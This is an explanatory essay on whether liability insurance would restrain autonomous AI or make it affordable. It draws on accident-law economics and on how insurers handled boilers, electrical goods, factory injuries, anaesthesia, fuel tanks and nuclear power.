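# Does insuring AI risk restrain autonomous AI or make it affordable?

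## How liability and insurance put a price on harm

Liability insurance is a contract in which a customer pays an insurer a regular premium, and the insurer pays what the customer owes to people the customer harms. Drivers, surgeons and power companies have long bought it. It now matters for artificial intelligence because companies let AI systems send payments, drive cars and run code on their behalf. Some of those systems have *autonomy*, meaning they take consequential actions without a person approving each one. Under *human review*, a person checks or approves an action before it takes effect. Review takes time and adds to the wage bill. Autonomy avoids both, but the company is exposed to claims for any damage the system does, so the terms on which an insurer will cover that damage affect how closely the company supervises the system.

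Insurance could restrain autonomous AI or help it spread. A high premium, a strict policy condition or a refusal of cover may lead a company to use the system less, watch it more closely or add safeguards. That effect is *restraint*. Insurance may also make it cheaper to pay for the system's losses than to supervise it, so that autonomy spreads. That effect is *licensing*, which here does not refer to government permits. Lawyers and economists who study accidents were debating the same choice long before AI, and most of the useful concepts come from their work.

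### Negligence and strict liability

Accident law has two basic rules. Under *strict liability*, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under *negligence*, they pay only if they took less than "due care", a standard that courts set. According to *Liability for Accidents*, a survey by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005), negligence is the dominant rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

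In the survey's model, x is what someone spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm if one happens. The cost to society is x + p(x)h, which is smallest at some level of care x*. Under strict liability, a person pays for both the care and the harm, so they face the same total cost and choose x*. Under negligence, if courts set due care at x*, a person who spends x* owes nothing for the harm, so they also choose x*.

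Negligence and strict liability differ in how they affect the amount of an activity people do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separated the *care level*, how carefully someone does a thing each time, from the *activity level*, how much of it they do. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care owes nothing to the pedestrians he still hits, so he ignores the risk to them when deciding whether to take a trip for pleasure. Careful taxi drivers don't pay for accidents either, so competition keeps fares too low and they carry too many passengers. Under strict liability, fares rise by the average cost of the accidents, and people take fewer taxis.

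Suppose due care costs $2 a trip, and the accidents that happen despite it cost an average of $1 a trip. Under strict liability, the driver pays for both, so a trip goes ahead only if it is worth more than $3 to somebody. Under negligence, a careful driver pays only for the care, so a trip goes ahead if it is worth more than $2. Trips worth between $2 and $3 therefore happen under negligence, even though they cost society more than they bring in.

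The same arithmetic applies when an AI system improves. If it makes half as many errors per action but the company has it take three times as many actions, total errors rise by half.

Scholars disagree about which liability rule should govern AI. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil favours strict liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that it spares courts from working out what reasonable care means in a highly technical field, and that a negligence standard would only hold developers to safety practices that are already well established. Mark Geistfeld objects on insurance grounds, in a paper whose abstract the law professor Christopher Robinette posted online. Many accident victims already have health insurance, so a company's liability policy often covers the same injury as the victim's own policy, and customers pay for the duplication through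 higher prices. Geistfeld argues that strict liability would greatly increase this overlap and could leave the people it protects worse off if the gain in safety were worth less than the extra cost of insurance.

### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), Robert Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley, distinguished a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden, from a price, which is a payment for doing something permitted. He classed negligence as a sanction and strict liability as a price.

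A sanction imposes its full penalty as soon as someone crosses a line, whereas under a price the amount owed rises gradually with the activity. A 1985 summary in the magazine *Regulation* describes how this difference affects behaviour. Most sanctions are heavy enough to deter nearly everyone, so people care a great deal about where the line is and hardly respond to a modest change in the penalty. A modest change in a price affects what many people do, because a good number of them were already close to indifferent.

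Cooter also advised officials to impose a sanction when they know how people ought to behave but cannot measure the harm in each case, and to charge a price when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is right. With a new technology, they may know neither the right behavior nor the size of the harm.

When the law puts a price on harm, whoever pays it decides whether to go ahead. Under strict liability, a company that earns more from an activity than the harm costs can carry on and compensate the victims, without a court judging whether the activity was a good idea. For an economist, that is the right result. Cooter thought economists had a blind spot here because, in the magazine's paraphrase, "not all misbehavior ought to be available for purchase". Much of the argument over autonomous AI is about whether human review is only a way of preventing losses. If it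 is, a company that finds a cheaper way of dealing with losses has done nothing wrong. But if people are owed a human decision in some matters, no later payment makes up for the lack of one.

Insurance makes liability and fines work more like prices. Under negligence law, a driver's expected liability jumps when they take less than due care, but an insured driver does not bear the full increase. The insurer pays, up to the policy limit, and the driver faces a higher premium the next year. Shavell's survey records that some countries delayed the sale of liability insurance because it might weaken incentives to take care, and that the Soviet Union banned it. Some American jurisdictions still forbid cover for punitive damages (sums that courts award to punish, on top of compensation) and for certain fines.

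### What a premium contains

For an insured company, the price of harm is mostly the premium. The premium is based on the *expected loss*, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its average size. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $200,000 loss has an expected loss of $200. An insurer will charge more than that, perhaps $300. The extra $100 is the *loading*, which pays for the insurer's expenses, its profit and the capital it holds against bad years. Insurers estimate the probability and size of losses from their *loss experience*, or record of past claims, so a hazard with no past claims is hard to price.

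It may seem odd to pay $300 to be rid of a $200 risk. But $200 is an average, and the customer will never face it. The customer will face either nothing or $200,000, and a small firm might not survive the second. Large firms can absorb such a loss and often buy insurance anyway, for the claims handling and safety advice that come with it, as Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out. (Cristian Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI, and so has a professional interest in the answer.)

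In the simplest form of licensing, a company that would never run a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin may be willing to pay $300 a year for insurance, and the activity goes ahead without becoming any safer. Some scholars count this as a benefit. Trout cites the argument that insurance helps small companies innovate and compete because they struggle to spread their own risks.

*Efficient Liability Law with Costly Insurance*, a paper on the law and economics of accidents, argues that precaution becomes more valuable when insurance carries a high loading, the part of the premium above the expected loss. In its example, a company that eliminates a risk with an expected loss of $200 saves $300 in premiums.

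All this depends on the customer being liable for the harm. In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, a response to a draft California report on advanced AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they do. A company that does not expect to be liable has no reason to buy cover. Requiring it by law to buy cover would not solve the problem, because premiums would no longer reflect the risk.

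### Price, conditions and refusal

An insurer can act on a customer by charging more, by attaching conditions to the policy or by declining to sell one.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue put the most emphasis on price. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), and in a condensed version for the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, they compare premiums to a tax on pollution. Car insurers often take 20 percent off the premium of an owner who fits Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. The insurer does not require the device, so owners buy it if it is worth the money to them, and the rest pay the higher premium. Ben-Shahar and Logue regard this as an advantage over government rules, which impose the same measure on everyone. The higher premium is also a price in Cooter's sense, because customers are allowed to pay it instead of taking care.

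Policy conditions work more like a sanction than a price. A policy may require particular safety practices, and an insurer that finds a serious breach after an accident may refuse the claim. The customer then loses the whole payout, a sudden jump in cost that comes only after the harm and only if the insurer checks for a breach.

Insurers come closest to banning an activity when they refuse to cover it. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, calls insurers gatekeepers. Most Americans cannot get a mortgage without home insurance, most states forbid driving without liability cover, and a doctor or lawyer will find it hard to practise without a professional policy. In each case a lender, a statute or an employer makes the insurance necessary. Where nobody requires insurance, a company that no insurer will cover can carry on without it.

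### Moral hazard and the judgment-proof company

*Moral hazard* means that people have less incentive to take care once someone else pays for the loss. Insurers counter it partly by leaving some of the loss with the customer, as a deductible does, and partly by tying the premium to the customer's behavior, which works only if they can observe that behavior. Shavell's survey shows that when insurers can observe care, customers buy full cover and still take the right amount of care, because any lapse raises their premium. When insurers cannot observe care, customers get partial cover and generally do not take the best level of care.

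Much therefore depends on what an insurer can check. Shavell (1986) suggests in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that insurers can easily verify a safety device but may be unable to tell how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant. A similar difference probably exists with AI. An insurer can confirm that a company requires a person to approve large payments, but it is much harder to confirm that the person reads them.

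That article is mainly about customers with too little to lose. A company is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay the damages it could owe, and the part it could not pay does not deter it. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 like one that would cost $30,000. They may take too little care or take up an activity they should have left alone. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

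Such a company also has little reason to insure. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would not otherwise bear. But if they bought it anyway, or the law required it, they would pay for the full risk and might decide that the activity was not worth it. Insurance can therefore reduce activity, which is the opposite of the licensing story. The effect on care still depends on checking. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce it when they cannot.

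In the earlier example, a company faces a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of doing $200,000 of harm. A precaution costing $80 a year would halve that chance, cutting the expected yearly loss from $200 to $100, so it is worth having. If we ignore the loading and assume the company looks only at averages, whether it buys the precaution depends on who pays for the harm.

| The company's position | What the $80 precaution saves it each year | Does it buy the precaution? |
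|---|---|---|
| Owns $1 million, has no insurance | $100 | Yes |
| Owns $1 million, full cover, same premium whatever it does | $0 | No |
| Owns $1 million, full cover, premium follows its care | $100 | Yes |
| Owns $50,000, has no insurance | $25 | No |
| Owns $50,000, must buy full cover, premium follows its care | $100 | Yes |

Insurance leads the company with $50,000 to take more care, but the company with $1 million takes at most as much care as it would without insurance.

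### Do insurers regulate?

Trout builds a theory on that contrast. Insurance has a *net regulatory effect* when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates, so that harm is lower than it would have been without insurance. This can happen only if something had already pushed care away from the right level. The textbook case is a firm with too few assets. Trout also lists overconfident managers, firms that expect a government rescue, and safety research that no single firm will fund because its rivals would benefit too. How much insurers then reduce harm in practice depends on the risk, the customer, the type of insurer and the structure of the market.

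Nobody disputes that insurers sometimes reduce harm, and Ben-Shahar and Logue think they do it often and can do it better than government. An insurer saves money whenever it prevents a loss, and it wins customers if it can find precautions that cost less than they take off the premium. It also has data on thousands of similar cases, while a court sees only the case in front of it. They point out that car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and that the insurance industry developed many of the standards behind fire and building codes. They also cite some direct evidence that workplaces, especially at larger firms, became safer where insurers tied employers' premiums to their injury records.

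The leading sceptics are Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who wrote *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout summarises the sceptics' evidence that some insurers failed to control moral hazard, failed to coordinate with one another, or priced risks too low to win customers. Some helped policyholders escape liability through box-ticking or by hiding information. Logue, though on the other side, concedes that insurers seldom inspect a customer's business and order specific changes. Logue attributes this partly to the law in most American states, under which an insurer that carries out a safety inspection badly may have to pay people who are later hurt.

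Much of the disagreement depends on the baseline. A company with deductibles and inspections looks well regulated compared with an insured company that nobody monitors. But it may be no more careful than it would be if it were uninsured and solvent, because the insurer has only restored the care that its own policy reduced. The evidence on Lojack discounts and fire codes does not settle which comparison applies. The workplace evidence is better because it concerns injuries, but it comes from a field where claims are frequent and insurers have decades of loss experience.

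Trout expects insurance to have the most potential in rare catastrophes that harm people who aren't the firm's customers, because they can't respond to the danger by taking their business elsewhere. Studies of environmental liability give this some support. Trout reads them as strong evidence that companies with few assets take less care, and as evidence that compulsory insurance can help. However, insurers have the fewest past claims to learn from when catastrophes are rare. For advanced AI, Trout proposes a legal requirement to insure and a specialised insurer, but concedes that neither is likely to appear by default.

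### What insurers will cover

An insurer can restrain or license only the risks it is willing to take on. Baruch Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) set out the standard checklist of nine criteria. Losses should occur at random, and often enough for the insurer to learn from them. The average loss should be moderate, the largest possible loss bearable, and moral hazard small. The premium must be high enough for the insurer and low enough for the customer, who must also accept the limits of the cover. The cover must be consistent with public policy and the law.

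Few risks fully meet every criterion, and insurers treat the criteria as matters of degree. Two problems recur. *Tail risk* is the risk of rare losses far larger than the usual ones, which makes the limit on size hard to meet. *Accumulation risk* is the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. A thousand separate $300 premiums no longer protect the insurer if all thousand customers claim in the same week. Both kinds of loss tend to fall on the victims, the company that caused them or taxpayers.

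### Telling restraint from licensing

When insurers take on a hazard, insurance may lead to less use or better supervision, or it may make unsupervised use affordable. A fall in claims does not by itself show which happened. Claims per use measure care and the number of uses measures activity, but insurers usually have much better records of claims per use. The effect of insurance also depends on whether the company, without cover, would have stopped, supervised more, or gone ahead with no money to pay victims.

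Insurance can also both restrain a technology and make it affordable. An insurer that requires inspections may make a dangerous machine safer, and many more buildings may install it for that reason.

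## Boilers, electricity and factory machines: how insurers handled earlier hazards

Supporters of insurance for AI often cite the history of insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says insurance opened ocean trade to small merchants and later helped industry absorb steam, electricity and heavy machinery. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says insurance has accelerated every transformative technology since steam. Several of Trout's co-authors work for insurers or brokers, which is a reason to check the cases one by one. The claim needs evidence that insurers made these hazards safer and that people used the technology more as a result.

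### Steam boilers

Before 1866 a steam boiler exploded in the United States about once every four days, according to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2023). In 1865 the loss of the steamboat Sultana on the Mississippi killed more than 1,800 people. The next year, members of a discussion club in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. According to Munich Re, which now owns the company, the founders considered the payout secondary. The policy gave a factory owner a reason to let an inspector in and a reason to trust the inspection, since the company would have to pay if its inspector missed something.

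*Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper by Fitch from about 1916, traces the combination of boiler inspection and insurance to England. A Manchester association began inspecting boilers in 1855 but paid nothing when one exploded, and a company founded in 1859 was the first to add insurance. In Hartford's early years, a factory with two boilers running at 80 pounds of pressure paid $40 a year for $4,000 of cover, and up to $60 at higher pressures. By Fitch's time, inspection took about half of all premium income. Fitch counted it as part of the basic cost of cover, alongside expected claims, and put only commissions and administration in the loading.

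Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors reported nearly 1.7 million defects and classed more than a tenth of them as dangerous. Fitch wrote that inspection steadily lowered the share of premiums paid out in claims, and warned that insurers who spent less on inspectors would lose far more on explosions. The defects are good evidence that inspectors found real dangers. It is harder to say how many explosions they prevented, because Fitch had no comparable group of uninspected boilers, and owners who bought insurance may already have been more careful.

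Railway locomotives are the closest thing to a comparison group, because most of their boilers were uninsured. These boilers exploded often, but explosions fell noticeably within a year or two after a federal commission began to require approval of their design, construction and inspection. Inspection apparently reduced explosions whether insurers or the government required it. In factories, insurers paid for inspections at a time when the government often did not.

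Insurance did not obviously hold back the use of steam. Hartford had 2,500 boilers under its care by 1869, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, and thirteen American companies sold boiler cover by Fitch's time. Factories were replacing two or three small boilers with a single large one. Fitch thought boiler casualties were still higher in the United States than in England, and blamed the national spirit of "hustle". An explosion at Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property, when insurers considered $5,000 of cover per boiler a proper average.

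### Electrical goods

Electrical equipment brought a new cause of fires, and in 1894 American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with it. The laboratory wrote safety standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. Trout and colleagues describe how its mark spread without any law requiring it. Insurers used the mark to judge whether a risk was insurable, and retailers and wholesale buyers asked for it. Regulators and courts later began to refer to the laboratory's standards. In 1896 fire underwriters also founded the National Fire Protection Association, whose model codes most state and local governments have adopted. Insurers encourage enforcement by grading how well each community enforces its codes and pricing cover accordingly.

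This arrangement saved insurers most of the cost of inspection. A boiler inspector had to visit every boiler and return as it corroded, but the laboratory could test one lamp and certify the whole design. Certification also worked more like one of Cooter's sanctions than a price, because a manufacturer either had the mark or did not, and could not pay a little extra to sell without it.

The evidence on fires is modest. In 1996 the laboratory introduced a standard for arc-fault circuit interrupters, devices that cut the power when wiring sparks. The National Electrical Code, which the fire association drafts, began requiring them in 1999. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the devices could prevent half or more of electrical fires. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell roughly 27 percent, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Trout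 and colleagues do not separate the effect of the devices from other changes in those years. They also give no fire rate for the laboratory's early decades, when insurers were most involved. In the meantime electricity reached nearly every home.

CSIS raises a different objection, that insurers who write safety rules are accountable only to their shareholders and need not consider harms they will never pay for. It responds that legislatures have often failed to act, or have acted after the technology had changed.

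### Factory machines

In the early twentieth century, most American states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers charged more to employers with worse records, at least to some extent, and sent engineers to factories to recommend guards and safer methods. Trout and colleagues report that injury rates fell by 50 percent between 1926 and 1945. They attribute the fall to better technology and safety practices, which insurers' engineers helped to spread.

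It is unclear how much of that fall insurers caused. The historian Aldrich, whose book *Safety First* is Ben-Shahar and Logue's source, also credits government regulation, companies' own safety campaigns and a new belief that managers as well as workers were responsible for accidents. Unions grew quickly in the late 1930s, and machines were changing throughout. Ben-Shahar and Logue also cite evidence that workplaces were safer where premiums followed injury records, which is more specific than the national trend.

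According to *Improving Workplace Safety in the Ontario Manufacturing Industry, 1914–1939*, a business history article, Ontario first tried safety standards and factory inspection, but accident rates did not fall. Employers invested in safety only after a compensation law made injuries expensive. A public board ran the compensation scheme, so the cost that the law imposed on employers led them to invest without any need for private insurers.

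Workers' compensation laws did not reduce accidents in American coal mining as they did in manufacturing. They gave injured miners more money, which may have weakened the miners' reason to take care, and foremen could not easily watch men working alone underground.

Factories did not lower their injury rates by running fewer machines, and even at the lower rates a very large number of workers were hurt. *Industrial Health and Safety*, a wartime US government document, counts 36,500 people killed at work in 1942 and 1943, farm workers included, and about 4.7 million killed or injured in all. Without a matching count for the 1920s, these figures can't show whether the total rose or fell.

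### Anaesthesia

The best documented success comes from medicine. In the early 1980s anaesthesiologists were 3 percent of insured American doctors but accounted for 11 percent of the money paid for patient injuries, and their premiums soared. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) describes the profession's response, a project that began in 1984 and that Cheney directed. Serious injuries from anaesthesia are too rare for one hospital to learn much from its own, but insurers kept a detailed file on each malpractice claim. Volunteer anaesthesiologists read the files at the insurers' offices and by 1999 had collected more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations.

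Fourteen of the first 900 claims involved young, healthy patients whose hearts had stopped suddenly under spinal anaesthesia. Their doctors had treated the arrest appropriately, yet six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. Cheney's team recommended giving adrenaline earlier. It also found that breathing problems caused an especially large share of deaths and brain damage. The society drew on this finding when it wrote standards requiring pulse oximetry, which measures oxygen in the blood, and exhaled carbon dioxide tests to confirm that a breathing tube is in the right place.

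Insurers then gave premium discounts to doctors who complied. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) lists the discounts state by state, mostly between 15 and 25 percent. A Louisiana insurer required oximeters. The main malpractice pool in Massachusetts had averaged six to eight claims a year for oxygen deprivation. It received none between January 1988 and March 1989, and two in the eleven months after that.

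Trout and colleagues report that about 1 in 10,000 patients died in the 1970s, and that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that two decades later. Medical Economics gives a rate of 2 in 10,000 for the early 1980s, so the starting point is uncertain, but the improvement is large on either figure.

Cheney is cautious about the cause because the project had no count of the anaesthetics given, so it could not calculate a rate, and because old claims cannot prove what prevented new ones. Still, the pattern of claims suggests that monitors helped. Claims for inadequate ventilation, which monitors should detect, became less common, while claims for difficult intubation, which monitors would not prevent, stayed about level.

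The pooled claims themselves are harder to credit with the improvement in safety. *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*, published by the patient safety foundation APSF, reports that doctors covered by one insurer, CRICO, had given some 280,000 anaesthetics since August 1985 without a major catastrophe during surgery. At the old death rate of 1 in 10,000, about 28 patients would have died, although deaths and major catastrophes during surgery do not match exactly. But the project published its first major analysis only in 1988, more than two years after that period began. Cheney argues that the claims were the only national evidence at the time, but not that the society needed them to write its standards. The society also paid for the project, while insurers contributed the files and the discounts.

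None of these accounts gives the number of operations, but total deaths would have risen only if surgeons had operated more than ten times as often. The discounts also rewarded additional supervision, since the anaesthesiologist stayed in the room and got better instruments.

### Underground fuel tanks

None of these cases has a proper comparison group. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) has one, drawn from petrol stations in the American Midwest. Federal rules of 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a public fund that covered cleanup for a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank per year, regardless of the tank's age. The Michigan and Illinois funds became insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new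 claims in 1995 and left owners to buy private insurance.

Private insurers set premiums according to the tank. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank at least 35 years old. It gave discounts for better leak detectors and added a surcharge after a leak. Michigan's annual leak rate then fell from 6.51 to 2.56 per 100 sites, while Illinois's fell from 5.23 to 2.82. Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference of more than 20 percent of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years, at an average cleanup cost of $125,000 each.

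About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from owners retiring old tanks at stations that stayed open, and the rest came from leak-prone stations closing. Insurance did not close more stations overall. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still active fell from about 90 to 34 percent in both states, and traffic grew at similar rates. Michigan's premiums changed which stations closed, but there is no sign that they reduced driving.

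The study compares only three states, and Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve as a federal deadline for corrosion protection approached in 1998. Michigan's tank owners might also have reported fewer of their leaks. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because the fine for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day and the insurer paid to clean up leaks that were reported.

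That last argument is weaker than it looks. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2011) reviewed 25 tank policies and found that they could leave owners without cover for leaks that began before a set date. Three of the twelve insurers also ended cover for tanks that owners had taken out of use. Owners without cover had less to gain from reporting leaks, and some of the oldest leaks were left to the owner or the state.

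The study also compares two kinds of insurance, since Michigan's alternative was a public fund that charged careful and careless owners the same. It is strong evidence that premiums tied to risk work better than a flat fee, but it does not show that insured owners are more careful than uninsured owners who can pay for their own leaks. Many stations were too small to pay for theirs, and Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that this makes insurance useful. Fines do little to deter firms that cannot pay them, and firms ignore safety rules that agencies rarely enforce.

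### Did insurance spread the technology?

The evidence that insurance increased the use of these technologies is weaker than the evidence that it made people more careful. Boilers were exploding every four days because many factories and steamboats already used them. Electrical equipment was already causing fires before Underwriters Laboratories was founded, and American insurers set up their crash-testing institute in 1959, after demand for cars had surged. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company of 1752 with helping Philadelphia to grow safely, but they also say the city was already growing faster than its ability to fight fires.

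Insurers have more influence over how much of an activity takes place when someone else requires cover, as in Logue's examples. Most major oil terminals refuse tankers without liability cover, so when the United States and its allies cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude in 2012, Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS. Trout and colleagues note that electric utilities would not invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their losses. Railways, however, ran mostly uninsured locomotives for decades, so CSIS's view that an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited is too strong as a general rule.

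### Why these hazards suited insurers

Insurers had plenty of accidents to learn from. Boilers exploded every few days, and American fuel tanks still had about 12,000 new leaks a year in the 2000s. Anaesthetic injuries were rare in any one hospital, but 35 insurers found enough to study by pooling their files. The harm was also easy to see, or at least to detect with a soil test.

Most of the losses were independent, since a boiler that burst in Ohio did not weaken one in Maine. Thirty-six boilers exploded together at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894, but they were all on one site, and insurers could manage such concentrated risks by limiting each policy and sharing large ones with other insurers.

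Known precautions worked, and insurers could check them. An inspector could examine a boiler plate, and an underwriter could ask how old a tank was. Where supervision was difficult, as in coal mines, workers' compensation did less good.

The technology also changed slowly enough for old claims to remain useful. Cheney notes that a malpractice claim usually reaches the database about five years after the injury. Trout and colleagues hope that AI insurers can learn faster than earlier insurers did, because developers release new AI agents after about eight months, compared with about ten years for a car. But faster releases do not make lawsuits finish sooner, and a five-year-old claim would concern an AI system that few companies still used. Trout and colleagues accept that past claims will be a poor guide, so they want insurers to test AI systems directly, as Hartford's inspectors did with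 boilers.

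## Nuclear power: private cover under a legal cap on liability

Unlike boiler explosions and fuel leaks, serious reactor accidents are so rare that insurers have almost no past losses to work from, and a single accident could cost more than all the insurers together are willing to cover. Yet American utilities have run privately insured reactors since the late 1950s under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the industry's liability for an accident.

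### Why utilities wanted a cap

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but utilities held back because they could not buy enough insurance. In 1956 insurers formed a pool to share the risk of every reactor and offered $60 million of cover. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. A bad accident could still have cost far more, and the utility would have owed the rest.

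Power companies and their suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of nuclear power without a limit on liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report by the consultancy ICF for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. Industry witnesses repeated the warning when the act later came up for renewal. Companies that want legal protection have every reason to say this, but some investors still act on the same fear. In 2026 Japanese lenders held up a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama because they might have to pay for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times story. American officials had told the lenders that they would not have to pay, but had not put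 the promise in writing.

The 1957 Act capped liability at $560 million per accident, and the industry owed victims nothing beyond that. Private insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the next $500 million. The government's share was a *backstop*, a promise to pay losses above what private insurers and the industry can bear.

### Who pays today

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool that reactor owners fund. Owners pay almost nothing into it in advance. If an accident costs more than the plant's private policy covers, all owners of large reactors in the country pay an equal amount per reactor, even those who had nothing to do with the accident.

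The table shows the current amounts, from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers' pool, under the plant's own policy | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million for each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 percent more | About $0.8 billion |
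| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the private policy would pay $500 million, and reactor owners would pay the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. The law limits each year's payment to $24.7 million per reactor, so owners would have about two years to pay. If victims needed the whole pool, collecting it would take nearly seven years.

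The federal backstop effectively ended for large reactors in November 1982, when the eightieth reactor joined the pool and the industry's own layers of cover passed $560 million. Congress has since committed to considering further relief if an accident's damage exceeds the industry's cover, but the Act names no source of funds. The backstop still covers reactors under 100 megawatts. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need a single private policy of at most $74 million, and the government would pay the rest of the damage up to $560 million. Owners of small new reactors therefore get something close to the 1957 arrangement and stay out of the pool.

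Congress has renewed the Act five times, most recently in 2024, when it extended the Act by 40 years to the end of 2065. The trade association, NEI (2021), had asked for at least 50 years or no expiry date. A draft of the NRC's 2021 report to Congress proposed ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the law as old reactors closed and new designs arrived. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, treats the expiry dates as one of the Act's better features because they stop a scheme from outliving its purpose. Extending the Act by 40 years removes most of that benefit.

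### Channelling

Suppose a faulty valve causes a release of radiation. Victims could sue the plant's operator, the valve maker, the reactor's designer and its maintenance firm, and each would blame the others. *Channelling* directs all of this liability to the operator. Many countries do it by making the operator the only party that victims can sue. In the United States, the operator's policy and the industry pool cover almost anyone who contributed to the accident, so they would pay even if victims sued another firm.

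Insurers like channelling because they can offer only a limited amount of cover. Without it, every supplier would want its own nuclear policy, which would use up cover that could have gone to the plant. An insurer that had sold policies to the utility, the valve maker and the designer might also face claims on all three from one accident. Insurers would respond to this accumulation risk by offering less cover to everyone. Channelling lets them put their whole limit behind one policy per site. American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers don't have to worry about silent cover (cover under policies that neither name nor exclude a loss).

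Victims also benefit, because operators must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release. A claimant then has to show only an injury, its cost and that the radiation caused it, which is close to strict liability, up to the cap. The drawback is that a supplier who will never pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one, so the utility has to make up for that through its contracts and its own checks.

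With one responsible party, an insurer also knows whose behaviour to watch, which is part of why Trout thinks insurers regulate best when the law makes a single party liable. It is less clear how far nuclear premiums reward care. Arceneaux and colleagues, who took much of their account from the insurers' pool, report that the reactor's size and location affect the premium most, and neither changes once the plant is running. The insurers also add a credit or a charge for the plant's operating record, including its radioactive releases and its standing with the regulator. The average premium for a single-reactor site is about $1.1 million a year, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

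The insurers hold about three quarters of each premium in reserve for ten years, then return part of it based on the whole industry's claims record. In 2018 they returned 92 percent of the 2008 reserve. Careful operators therefore share the refund with careless ones. The second layer doesn't reward care either, since every reactor owes the same amount. The fee for the government's old backstop depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so, as Trout points out, it could only have encouraged care in choosing how large a plant to build.

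### Three Mile Island and the operators' institute

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures, design problems and operator mistakes partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radioactivity escaped, and Arceneaux and colleagues report no detectable effect on anyone's health. Insurers opened a claims office within a day of the governor advising pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters advanced families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not spend, and families returned several thousand dollars. In all, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of private cover then available. Neither this accident nor any since has drawn on the industry pool.

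The owner lost the reactor and faced a cleanup that took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid for harm to the public. An operator therefore has a great deal to lose from a meltdown, even with a cap on liability.

Later in 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects and rates each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other utilities. It does not publish the ratings but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who can see how their plants compare with others. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, gave premium discounts to plants with good ratings.

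NEIL mainly covers damage to the plant, so its discounts applied to the kind of loss that had proved larger at Three Mile Island. After the accident the NRC also began to require insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion per site, and NEIL is the only company that sells this insurance. NEIL also carries part of the liability insurers' risk, about 27 percent in 2019. Utilities thus inspect one another and, through NEIL, pay for one another's damage.

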